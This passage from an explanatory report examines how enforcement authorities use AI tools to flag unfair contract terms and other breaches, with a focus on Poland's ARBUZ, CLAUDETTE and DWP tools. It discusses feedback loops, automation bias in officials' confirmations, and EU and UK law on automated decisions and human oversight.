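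There is less evidence on feedback. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the same research, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment did not test it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe another experiment, in which laypeople predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The participants hardly changed their answers in response to an algorithm, even after feedback showed them how accurate the algorithm was. Feedback about their own mistakes, rather than a tool's accuracy, did help the people who labelled medical images.

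Enforcement officials rarely get that second kind of feedback in their ordinary work. If an official wrongly confirms the flag on the gym's clause, the gym may complain, but it may also decide that rewriting a lawful clause is cheaper than arguing with the authority. The official would then see that the gym had changed its contract after one letter, and would reasonably take this as a sign that the flag was right.

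## Screening consumer contracts for unfair terms, 2017–2026

Software that looks for unfair terms in consumer contracts began as university research. By 2023 Poland's consumer protection authority, UOKiK, was using such a tool, ARBUZ, to collect contracts from the internet, flag suspicious clauses and draft letters to firms. Officials confirm or reject the flags, and their decisions seem to go back into the tool's database. If officials confirm flags carelessly, ARBUZ could learn from their mistakes, but there is very little public information about whether this has happened.

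### CLAUDETTE's labelled contracts

The best-known research system, CLAUDETTE, searches the terms of service of online platforms for unfair terms. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, 2019) presents the system as a way to automate part of this work for consumer organisations and agencies, which have the power to fight unfair terms but sometimes lack the resources.

Legal experts read 50 contracts, containing over 12,000 sentences, and marked the clauses that they considered potentially unfair under EU law. *LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal tests for language models, reuses their eight categories. These cover clauses that:

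- let the provider change the terms or the service
- let the provider suspend or end the service at its discretion
- limit the provider's liability
- let the provider change or delete a user's content
- send all disputes to arbitration
- fix where a consumer must sue, wherever the consumer lives
- fix which country's law applies
- treat using the service as agreeing to the contract

The gym's clause about changing its rules would belong in the first category.

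The researchers then trained a model to predict the experts' marks. In an early test with 20 contracts, they trained it on 19, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each contract. Its precision was 0.62, meaning that the experts had not marked about 38 of every 100 sentences it flagged. With the larger collection, the researchers compared several kinds of model, including one that took the order of sentences into account. Using the order might help if the paragraph that lets gym members leave for free comes straight after the suspicious clause, but probably not if it comes four pages later.

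Even a perfect score would have shown only that the model's output matched the experts' judgments, because no court had ruled on most of these clauses. *AI in search of unfairness* (2022), from the same project, argues that software can automate the legal assessment "to a certain extent".

*Memory networks for consumer protection* (2020) expanded the collection to 100 contracts and focused on five categories. More than half of the potentially unfair clauses limited the provider's liability or let the provider end the service, while arbitration clauses appeared in only 43 of the contracts. The researchers also linked clauses to legal reasons so that the system could show why it had flagged a clause. Officials can then check the reason, which the Dutch benefits officials could not do, but a plausible reason can also make a wrong flag more persuasive.

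CLAUDETTE's experts marked the contracts themselves, and the model learned from that fixed collection. It therefore had independent labels and no feedback loop.

### Newer models that look up examples

Later systems cover more languages and more kinds of clause. Experts from two consumer organisations tried out a German prototype that recognised over 50 kinds of clause in online shops' terms with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.84. It could also extract 21 kinds of detail from them. Extracting details can simplify the legal check. For example, if software can extract a notice period, a fixed rule can compare it with the legal minimum, without a model estimating how unfair the clause looks.

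More recent tests use large language models. On 100 Chilean online contracts with 10,029 labelled clauses, models did substantially better when the software first looked up relevant material and added it to the prompt. With this help, medium-sized models that an office could run on its own computers performed nearly as well as larger cloud-based ones, at a lower cost.

A consumer authority could therefore screen contracts without sending them to an outside company. But such a system's answers depend on the material it searches as well as on the model, so adding to that material can change the answers even if the model stays the same. ARBUZ also combines language models with search.

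### How UOKiK built ARBUZ

Piotr Adamczewski, a director at UOKiK, described the project in 2022 at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting. According to the session's live captions, which may contain errors, he said that UOKiK had invited experts from universities and businesses to look at its data, and that together they had identified five possible tools, including one for detecting bid rigging. UOKiK chose contract terms because it had its best data there. Checking them was also its most time-consuming work of this kind, though "not so challenging for our employees". That is a sensible reason to automate a task, but people may also be tempted to skim work they find undemanding.

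UOKiK already had about 10,000 clauses it knew to be unfair. Its staff turned them into a structured database by hand. For each clause, they underlined which phrase was unfair and which was acceptable, and recorded the economic sector and the reason the clause was unfair. Up to 50 people worked on this at once, and it took thousands of hours.

Lawyers writing for Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, report that ARBUZ was trained on Poland's register of abusive clauses, among other sources. The register lists terms that a court has found unfair, and these rulings are valuable as labels because people made them before the tool existed. The labels are also selective, because UOKiK had mainly reacted to complaints until then, and its data probably contained fewer examples of the kinds of unfair term that consumers don't notice.

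UOKiK did not have enough data scientists to build the tool itself, so in 2021 it held a contest. According to OPI PIB, the first round selected five projects, and the winner of the second received a budget to develop its tool. Competitors were given access to part of the database and had 30 days to build a prototype. A jury of two UOKiK employees and two outside experts judged the prototypes on accuracy, not price. OPI PIB won, and none of the losing companies appealed, which Adamczewski considered unusual for a public contract.

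A contest like this tests how well a tool reproduces an authority's past verdicts. It is weaker evidence of how the tool will handle terms unlike any in the database. Traders may write such terms because they know which terms UOKiK has already challenged.

### From a web page to a letter

ARBUZ works in roughly five steps:

1. A crawler, which is a program that searches the web automatically, finds standard contracts and collects them. Staff can also scan paper contracts, which the software converts into text.
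2. The tool compares the meaning of phrases as well as their wording, so it can recognise a familiar term in different words.
3. It flags phrases that may be unfair and shows the reason recorded for similar terms.
4. An official marks each flagged phrase as fair or abusive.
5. The tool generates a soft letter to the firm from the confirmed flags and their reasons. According to Adamczewski, it can also generate the office's decision.

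ARBUZ is at stage 2 of the five-stage scale when it gives an official a flag with a reason, and at stage 3 when it drafts the letter. There is no sign that it has reached stage 4, where a letter goes out unless an official objects. Before ARBUZ flags anything, its crawler helps determine which contracts officials read.

Adamczewski said in a talk that the person using the tool "is just confirming the choosing of the tool". The quotation comes from captions of him speaking a second language, so the word "just" is not strong evidence of his view, and he may only have meant that the screen was easy to use. In the same talk he described the tool as an assistant that flags problems, and said that a human being finally decides and that it is impossible for AI to take over people's decisions.

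Still, as with the Home Office's IPIC, it is easier for an official to agree with the tool than to disagree. An official who confirms the flag on the gym's clause gets a reasoned letter almost immediately, but one who finds the paragraph that makes the clause fair gets no letter.

Adamczewski said that a flag was "somehow" a decision by the tool, although not an administrative one, and that it needed a lot of control. UOKiK was then preparing a procedure to set out who opens the files and who decides on the results. It had not yet settled whether such tools were assistants, co-workers or "maybe something more".

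When UOKiK announced the contest, the law firm GESSEL reported that the office wanted a tool for the preliminary analysis of contracts. In 2025 OPI PIB, the tool's developer, wrote that ARBUZ used its models and search methods "to fully automate tasks, from analysing content to generating documents". The difference between these descriptions is weak evidence that the tool's role in the office has grown, because one comes from a law firm's summary and the other from a developer's publicity. OPI PIB also wrote that the tool gives employees more time for other responsibilities. If so, they may not spend the time saved reading the flagged clauses more carefully.

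### What happens to a confirmation

Only employees with what Adamczewski called "special keys" can give the final confirmation. He said that if all 50 people working with the tool could give it, the database could quickly become unusable. This is the clearest sign that ARBUZ has a feedback loop, because careless verdicts could spoil the database only if the system stored them there.

In their February 2025 talk *Deploying AI-based tools*, two UOKiK lawyers, Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran (2025), listed "continuous human-led training and supervision of the tool" among the challenges of using ARBUZ. They also said that someone with relevant professional knowledge should verify a tool's results. So UOKiK kept training the tool after launch, but it is unclear whether that training uses officials' confirmations, new entries that staff prepare by hand, or both.

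With a search-based tool, an official's confirmation could affect later reviews even without retraining. Suppose a tool flags any clause that is at least 90% similar to a stored unfair term. A hurried official wrongly confirms the flag on the gym's lawful clause, and the system stores the clause as unfair. A week later the crawler finds a second gym that uses the same template. The tool flags the second gym's clause as a near-perfect match, and the official reviewing it sees that a colleague has already found the term unfair.

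One mistake is enough to cause this, whereas a single wrong label among 10,000 would barely change a retrained model. But the mistake is also easier to correct, because an official can see which stored term produced the match and delete it, while a model's score is hard to trace to one label. Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran recommend that staff be able to change earlier entries when the law changes, with safeguards against loss and improper interference. ARBUZ could have this weakness if newly confirmed terms are added to the ones it searches, but whether they are is unclear from the public descriptions of the tool.

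The special keys keep inexperienced staff from adding verdicts, but they don't stop an experienced official from hurrying. They may even add to the pressure. The 500 flags in the earlier example would take ten people about 17 hours each, but one person more than four working weeks. If colleagues prepare the verdicts and one person with a key approves them, that person may come to trust the colleagues just as an official can come to trust a tool.

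| Part of a feedback loop | What is known about ARBUZ |
|---|---|
| The tool influences which contracts officials read | Yes, through the crawler |
| The system stores officials' verdicts | Adamczewski's warning implies that it does |
| Stored verdicts change later flags | Unclear, though staff continue to train the tool |
| Overrides become examples of lawful terms | Unclear |
| Officials read some clauses that the tool did not flag | Unclear |
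| Someone tests the tool regularly | Unclear; an audience member asked in 2022, but the captions contain no answer |

If the system doesn't record when officials override a flag, its database will gain examples of unfair terms but none of lawful ones. The tool would then keep flagging the same lawful clause, however often officials overrode the flag.

### The 2023 judgment on equivalent terms

In September 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-139/22, which concerned a mortgage from the Polish bank mBank. It held that EU law does not prevent national authorities from treating a term as unfair merely because its content is equivalent to that of a term in Poland's national register. Lawyers writing for Chambers described the ruling more strongly, as holding that equivalence is in itself a ground for invalidating the term.

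They predicted that officials would take "a more mechanical approach" to clauses that ARBUZ flags as equivalent to registered ones. Until then, they wrote, officials had paid more attention to the contract as a whole.

An official who assesses the gym's clause in full has to consider the rest of the contract, while one who relies on equivalence asks whether the clause matches a registered term. A similarity score looks like the answer to that second question, so the official may see little left to decide.

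But two clauses can differ by a single word and have very different effects. A registered term might have given consumers three days to object, for example, while the gym gives its members thirty. In 2016, in a case about a Polish travel agency, the Court had also required that traders be able to contest a finding that two terms are equivalent before a court, which would consider all relevant circumstances, including the harm to consumers. An official who wants a finding to survive such a challenge still has to read the rest of the contract.

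The Court narrowed the legal test in an open ruling, and an official who carefully compares the effects of two terms is still making the decision, so the narrower test isn't drift in itself. But officials who mostly compare flagged clauses with registered ones may lose practice in the full assessment, which they would still need for new kinds of term that have no equivalent in the register.

There is little evidence on whether the prediction has come true. In its annual report for 2025, UOKiK describes charges against the concert organiser Live Nation over six contract terms, which followed complaints from consumers. The company had banned bags from its events and made people pay to store them. UOKiK objected that the terms did not define baggage and that the storage rules were unclear and contradicted one another. Matching one clause at a time with a register cannot reveal such a contradiction,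 so somebody evidently read the rules together.

However, a single prominent case is weak evidence about routine work. A mechanical approach would be easier to adopt in soft letters, which firms often receive without any published decision, and harder for outsiders to notice there.

The effect of the judgment also depends on what happens to the register. An earlier proposal would have kept the register running longer so that traders could compare their own terms with it, but according to UOKiK, the proposal failed.

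### What UOKiK's figures reveal about drift

Published evidence does not show whether ARBUZ has drifted. UOKiK's annual report for 2025 does not mention the tool or give the number of contracts screened, flags or overrides. The enforcement totals provide only indirect evidence. The 2023 figures in this table come from an earlier UOKiK annual report.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on unfair terms | 19 | 3 |
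| New proceedings on unfair terms | 11 | 16 |
| New preliminary investigations, all consumer protection | 209 | 134 |
| Soft letters, all consumer protection | 438 | 232 |
| Complaints and other reports received | 23,977 | 38,742 |

In late 2023, Chambers reported no significant increase in cases about unfair terms, but thought some might still be pending. In the later figures, decisions fell sharply, and soft letters fell by almost half while the number of reports rose by more than 60%.

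ARBUZ may still be useful. Proceedings can take years, so many of the 2023 decisions probably came from cases that began before the tool was in use. One decision can also cover many terms. In 2025, UOKiK imposed 18 fines in two decisions. The totals might also have been even lower without ARBUZ.

The figures make time pressure a less likely cause of drift at the last step, when officials sign the letters. UOKiK sent fewer than one soft letter per working day in 2025 across all consumer matters, far below Robodebt's 20,000 notices a week. If officials are hurrying, they are probably doing so when they read the flags, but there are no figures for that step.

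UOKiK does publish such figures for another kind of screening. In 2025 it analysed 385.2 million invoices from 148,500 entities to find firms that pay their suppliers late. It sent 177 soft letters and opened 20 new proceedings. A firm breaks the late-payment law only if its late and unpaid bills total at least PLN 2 million over three months. A firm that receives a letter can therefore check whether it reached that threshold, whereas the gym would have to argue about good business practice.

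The late-payment work also shows that a letter can change a firm's behaviour without a binding decision. UOKiK estimates that about half of the firms that received one improved their payment habits. More than 90% replied with an explanation of their situation. Letters about contract terms may be just as effective, even when they are based on a flag that was wrongly confirmed.

Enforcement against unfair terms can also be worth a lot to consumers. In 2025 PayPal made a binding commitment to UOKiK to repay Polish users 150% of the fees it had charged under terms UOKiK had challenged. One of the challenged clauses let PayPal change its contract, much like the gym's clause. An authority that reviewed every flag slowly might protect traders from mistakes but leave clauses like this in force for longer.

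### A second tool, for dark patterns

UOKiK has also been developing a tool to detect dark patterns on websites, in an EU-funded project scheduled to run from May 2023 to April 2026. In March 2026 it announced that it would next test and present the tool and prepare guidelines on its own use of AI (UOKiK, 2026). Its president, Chróstny, said that AI would "neither replace nor take over our role as guardians of consumer rights".

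The project team analysed more than 300 websites, mostly online shops, and extracted the code behind manipulative designs on 100 sites. It also ran experiments that tracked people's eye movements, facial expressions and brain activity while they looked at marketing messages. The prototype examines both a page's layout and its source code.

Officials may find its flags harder to check than ARBUZ's. An official can assess a contract term by reading the contract. But Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran point out that the source code of a shop's website does not reveal whether a message such as "18 users have purchased this product" is true. To find out, an official would need the shop's sales records.

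Sometimes a second visit to a website is enough to reveal a misleading practice. In 2023 UOKiK fined an online clothes shop more than PLN 100,000, partly because the countdown to the end of its special offer restarted every day. In a single screenshot, the countdown would have looked like an ordinary timer.

If officials confirm flags from screenshots alone, a tool trained on their verdicts will also flag honest shops that use the same kind of message. There is also no register that could be used to correct the tool. Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran note that dark patterns have no closed list and new ones keep appearing, so the tool will need regular updates.

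UOKiK also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on this task. The model had difficulty with subtle visual patterns, and people had to correct its false observations. Newer models interpret images much better, so these errors are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. But even a perfect reading of the page would not show whether 18 people had bought the product.

### Use by other authorities

OPI PIB announced in June 2025 that the European Commission was evaluating whether authorities elsewhere in the EU could use ARBUZ. The first talks had taken place in Brussels. Adamczewski said in 2022 that the EU was also working on tools for national agencies to share.

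Officials in another country would find it harder than UOKiK's staff to judge the tool's flags. Many people at UOKiK wrote entries for the database by hand, and they had assessed contract terms before ARBUZ existed. The child-welfare officials in Allegheny County, who noticed many of their tool's errors, had also learned the job without it. Officials abroad would receive flags based on Polish verdicts they had no part in, and they could not use the shortcut from C-139/22 unless their own country had a comparable register.

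Authorities are trying to build their own expertise. UOKiK and its Italian counterpart started a course on AI in enforcement for the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network, and the course continues in 2026. In competition enforcement, UOKiK has joined 14 other European authorities in an EU-funded project to improve their data science and AI skills.

An authority with a tool like ARBUZ would need little new technology to reach stage 4. The tool already finds the contract, gives the reason and drafts the letter, so the authority would only have to send each letter automatically unless an official objected within, say, five days. The authority would probably start with soft letters, which are not binding, so it could argue that officials were still making every decision.

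## When a flag counts as a decision in law, 2018–2026

If UOKiK let ARBUZ send letters automatically unless an official objected, it could still name an official with the final say. That used to settle most legal questions about who had made a decision, because lawyers looked for the person with the legal power to act, and a signature showed that this person had acted. EU courts and regulators now also look at what the official contributed, at least when the decision concerns an individual. Companies gain much less from this change, and the most detailed new rules do not apply until December 2027.

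### Article 22 and the official's signature

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application.

A decision can be "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a person signs it. If the word meant that no person took part at all, an authority could avoid the article by having someone click "confirm". In guidelines from February 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation could not escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer needed the authority and competence to change the outcome.

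Article 22 works as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it, although it is worded as a right. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores. The ban has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. Enforcement authorities would usually need the last of these, and the GDPR's preamble gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. An authorising law must at least let the person have a human intervene, put their side of the case and challenge the decision. French and German law set further limits on automated official decisions.

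### The SCHUFA judgment

The credit-score case is usually called SCHUFA, after a German agency that predicts whether people will repay their loans. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for the data behind this, it disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

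The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse the loan.

The Court was worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to, but generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Treating the score as merely preparatory would therefore make Article 22 easy to circumvent.

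A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) found it less clear that a score can be a decision, and noted that the Court had relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The result could differ for a score that lenders treat as one factor among many. The Court did not specify what percentage counts as "almost all cases".

### A flag that officials nearly always confirm

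SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, whereas a flag and its confirmation usually come from the same authority. An authority could argue that the judgment does not apply to it, since the Court's concern about circumvention referred to a situation with three parties. But the Court also read "decision" broadly, to cover any act that significantly affects a person. The gap in legal protection that concerned the Court can also exist inside a single authority. The Dutch benefits officials did not know why the model had selected a file, so they could not have explained the selection to the parents.

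To judge whether officials draw strongly on a flag, a court would need to know how they work as well as how often they confirm flags. Careful officials with an accurate tool can confirm as many flags as hurried officials with a poor one. At the Polish job centres, a court would learn more from the reasons officials gave for leaving profiles unchanged than from the 0.6% override rate.

The flag must also have a significant effect. The Dutch model stopped a family's payments as soon as it selected them, with no official involved, so Article 22 would cover that step even without the SCHUFA judgment. A place near the top of a list may have no effect on someone if an official reads the file, finds nothing wrong and never contacts them. Rotterdam's ranking falls between these two cases because a high score could lead to a home visit.

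Authorities can design a queue so that officials have less reason to defer to a tool's score. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes how officials at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) received a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases and seemed to decide the outcomes themselves. Foxglove, which had set out to challenge the tool, concluded that the score did not influence their reviews.

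Other DWP tools are harder to judge from outside. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* reports that the charity was acting in a possible legal claim over the automated triage of requests for benefit advances. DWP had withheld details of its fairness assessment, saying they could help fraudsters. Claimants who cannot find out how officials respond to flags will struggle to prove that officials draw strongly on the flags.

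### The 2025 ruling on explanations

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check (C-203/22). The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used to produce her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the credit agency claimed that the information was a trade secret, it had to show it to the court or the data protection authority, which would weigh her right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

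A printout of Rotterdam's 500 decision trees would clearly fail this test. It would be much more useful to tell a welfare recipient that she would not have been near the top of the list if she had lived alone. Lighthouse Reports got answers of this kind by testing the model, so a city could too.

However, this right applies only to automated decisions. An authority that can show meaningful review by an official does not owe the explanation under this rule, even if the official relied partly on the score.

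### What protects a company

A company that runs the gym can't use these rights, because the GDPR protects only natural persons (human beings). A self-employed yoga teacher might have an argument if an authority automatically issued a binding decision about her contract. But a tool that scores her cancellation clause doesn't assess her reliability or behaviour, so her case would still be very different from OQ's.

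A company has to rely on ordinary administrative law. Before an authority makes a binding decision against the gym, it must let the gym see the case against it and reply. It must also give reasons for its decision, which the gym can appeal in court. In Poland, a specialised court in Warsaw hears appeals against UOKiK's decisions. The gym can point the court to the paragraph that lets members leave for free, whether or not the official read it. It can also contest a finding that its clause is equivalent to one in the register, a shortcut the Court of Justice accepted in C-139/22.

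These protections come with a binding decision, but a soft letter normally cannot be appealed. If the gym rewrites a lawful clause after receiving such a letter, no court will examine whether the official thought about the flag before sending it.

### Enforcement tools under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on those who develop and use "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. They include assessing whether people are entitled to essential public benefits, reducing or reclaiming those benefits, and assessing asylum and visa applications. Some police uses also count, such as profiling people during criminal investigations.

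A tool stays on this list even when an official is involved. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends only on the tool's intended purpose, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). Several of the draft's examples resemble tools that authorities already use.

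| What the tool does | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags benefit applications for an official to check for fraud | Yes | The flag determines who faces scrutiny, delay or possible refusal |
| Answers an official's legal questions about one applicant | Yes | The answers influence the decision |
| Finds the legal provisions an official may need, without assessing the case | No, exempt | It only prepares for the assessment |
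| Recommends which office should handle an application | No | It does not assess entitlement |
| Assesses companies' claims for reimbursement | No | It does not assess natural persons |

The example in the first row is an ordinary stage 2 arrangement, in which the tool flags cases and an official decides them. Even a stage 1 tool is high-risk if it ranks benefit applications by eligibility, because the order can affect when people get their money.

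Contract screening is not on Annex III's list of high-risk uses. The Commission says the list is exhaustive, although it can add uses under certain conditions. A consumer authority that looks for unfair terms is not investigating crimes or deciding who gets a benefit, and it usually assesses companies' documents. But if a court used the same software to help it interpret the gym's contract, the software would probably be high-risk, because Annex III includes tools that help judicial authorities apply the law to the facts.

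### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some tools that would otherwise be high-risk, if they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. One of its conditions covers tools that perform a preparatory task. An authority might hope to rely on that condition for a flagging tool, since an official still has to assess the case.

Under the Commission's draft, that argument would rarely succeed. Indexing files or looking up the law can count as preparation, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot, because it plays a decisive role. Developers also can't avoid the rules by splitting a tool into harmless-looking parts, since the Commission would assess their combined effect. Any listed system that profiles people stays high-risk whatever its task, so Rotterdam's risk score would stay high-risk for that reason alone.

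Neither the Commission nor the Court of Justice accepts that a score is only preparatory because someone else takes the final step. The Court looks at how much people rely on the score in practice, while the Commission looks at what the developer intended the tool to do. Under the Commission's approach, a benefits tool can therefore be high-risk even if every official checks its scores carefully.

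Another exemption, which could help authorities detect drift, covers software that compares completed decisions with earlier patterns, for instance to find an office that has suddenly stopped overriding flags. The software must not replace the original assessment without proper human review. Software that also evaluates the officials' personal characteristics is profiling them and loses the exemption.

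Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify, but they must document their reasoning and register the tool in an EU database, which gives outsiders at least some information to check.

### Human oversight and learning systems

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

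Awareness alone is a weak protection, as the pilots who shut down a working engine in the simulator showed. Article 14 does not set a minimum time per case or require tests with seeded cases. It is stricter for one kind of tool, remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though the rule has exceptions for police and border authorities.

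Other provisions of the AI Act deal directly with retraining. Their current wording is in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. Under Article 15(4), developers of systems that continue to learn in use must eliminate feedback loops in which biased outputs could influence later inputs, or reduce them as far as possible. This requirement fits a tool that learns from officials' confirmations, because its flags influence those confirmations.

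Article 10 separately requires developers to examine training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and it makes no exception for models that learn in batches. A developer would therefore gain little by arguing that its model does not "continue to learn" because it stays frozen between quarterly updates.

Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a learning system do not count as substantial if the developer planned them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documents. An agency that wants to retrain its tool on officials' verdicts without a new assessment must therefore write down its plan in advance, so an auditor can later compare the plan with what happened.

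The plan depends on accurate measurement, though. If an agency promises to keep its tool's precision above 60% but counts every confirmed flag as correct, officials who confirm flags in a hurry can make a worsening tool's precision appear well above that level. Developers of benefits tools and most others on the list carry out the assessment themselves, so no outside body has to check this.

### The rules in force in December 2026

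Articles 14, 15 and 43 do not yet apply to any enforcement tool. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the digital omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties for uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

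Authorities have even longer for tools in use before that date. These tools must comply by 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly. It is uncertain whether retraining alone would count as such a change. If it does not, a benefits agency could keep training an existing tool on hurried confirmations until the 2030 deadline without breaching Article 15(4), though the GDPR would still apply.

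The omnibus also made it easier to check AI systems for discrimination. Developers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to the organisations that use such systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. An authority now has a clearer legal basis for checking whether its tool flags some ethnic groups too often.

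### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

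The Act replaces the general ban with a set of conditions. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

People have a right to contest automated decisions, so the campaign group Big Brother Watch went too far when it warned, before the Act passed, that they would have no recourse. Big Brother Watch's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* (2025) is more persuasive on the limits of the sensitive-data rule. It points out that ordinary data can stand in for sensitive data, as postcodes did in an English police force's tool for predicting reoffending. The Dutch childcare model used citizenship, which is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data either.

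It also objected that ministers would be able to redefine meaningful involvement by regulation. For now, the best guide is the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. In its AI guidance, the regulator has for years expected reviewers to weigh a recommendation against other available information, and to have the authority and competence to reject it. By that standard, an official who only has time to click "confirm" is not meaningfully involved.

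Courts can apply such a test when they have evidence of how people worked. Big Brother Watch cites a case in which Uber dismissed drivers after an automated process. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal found no meaningful human input, partly because the employees involved did not necessarily know enough to change the outcome.

### The medical matching tool

A DWP tool for disability benefits shows how much can depend on whether a review is meaningful. People claiming Employment and Support Allowance describe their medical condition in their own words, and the tool finds the closest match on the department's official list. The tool does not look for breaches, but it raises the same legal question as a flag.

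The first version of DWP's medical matching tool, from 2020, compared spellings and matched only 35% of conditions correctly. For example, it matched "chronic fatigue" to chronic renal failure. A language model replaced it in 2024 and matched 87% correctly in a test on 360 conditions, according to the department's public record of the tool, *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*. Software registers the claim under the closest match, and an official then reviews the case and decides on the benefit.

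The department states that "normal reviews/appeals apply" because an official makes the decision. Elsewhere in the same record, it says the eligibility decision is made "by the system - with the agent overseeing". The second description may just be careless drafting, since the tool only matches conditions, but the two descriptions have different legal consequences.

If the official's review is meaningful, the claimant has the ordinary right to appeal but none of the extra safeguards for automated decisions. If the official accepts the match without checking it, and the match determines the outcome, the decision may be solely automated. Because it uses health data, it would then fall under the stricter limits, and the department might not be allowed to make it this way. The claimant receives the same letter in both cases, so they cannot tell whether the review was meaningful.

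DWP recognised the risk that the review would not be meaningful, so it trained staff to check the match rather than simply accept it, and added a reminder to their on-screen task list. These steps are sensible, but the record contains no override rate or other evidence that staff follow the training.

The department's evidence on accuracy is also thin. It planned to check a sample of matches after the new model went live, but had not yet done so because staff seemed content with the results. The record also lists a monthly average accuracy of 91.4%, described as constantly reviewed, with no explanation of how the department measures it. If the department counts a match as accurate whenever officials leave it unchanged, the figure will rise when they stop checking.

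The improvement also gives staff less reason to keep checking, since errors have fallen from about two matches in three to one in twelve.

### Challenging a confirmed flag in court

Judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, does not depend on data protection law and is also open to companies. Kazim and Tomlinson identify several established grounds in English law that could apply when an official merely confirms a flag, although they noted in 2023 that courts had not yet used them this way.

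An official who has a choice must not give it up by automatically following a rule or another person's view, which lawyers call fettering a discretion. In *Lavender*, the case that Kazim and Tomlinson cite, a housing minister had refused permission to dig for gravel because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court overturned the refusal. The housing minister had fettered his discretion and, by in effect letting a colleague decide, had also unlawfully delegated his power. An official who confirms every flag is in much the same position, but defers to software instead of a colleague.

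Officials must also take relevant matters into account and make reasonable enquiries. If an official confirms the flag on the gym's clause without reading the rest of the contract, the gym could argue that the official missed the paragraph on leaving for free. It would not have to prove automation bias or show what the official was thinking. Kazim and Tomlinson think cases like this suggest that existing law can deal with many of the harms.

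They are less confident about claims that depend on proving over-reliance, such as a challenge to a triage system in which every high-risk case ends badly for the person concerned. Over-reliance usually develops gradually, and officials rarely admit to it. The best evidence would be data on how often officials depart from the tool's advice, but authorities may not collect this data in enough detail or publish it.

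The duty to give reasons may become less useful as a check on whether officials have considered a case. In the past, an official who had not thought about a case would have found it hard to write a convincing explanation. ARBUZ can attach a stored reason to a flag and insert that reason in the draft letter. If the official signs the letter without reading it, the recipient still gets a coherent explanation, and a judge has little evidence that nobody considered the case.

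Court challenges also leave out the breaches that a tool misses. A trader will not complain that the tool missed its unfair clause, and its customers may never learn that the tool scanned the contract.

### The official who takes the blame

When an official confirms a flag that turns out to be wrong, the official's name is on the decision. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator of a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over it. This can protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

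An official with a long queue and no access to the tool's reasons fits this description. The authority can say that a trained person approved the case, and the tool's developer can say that it only made a suggestion. The EDPS similarly warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Its example is the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to adjust school grades in 2020. An external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

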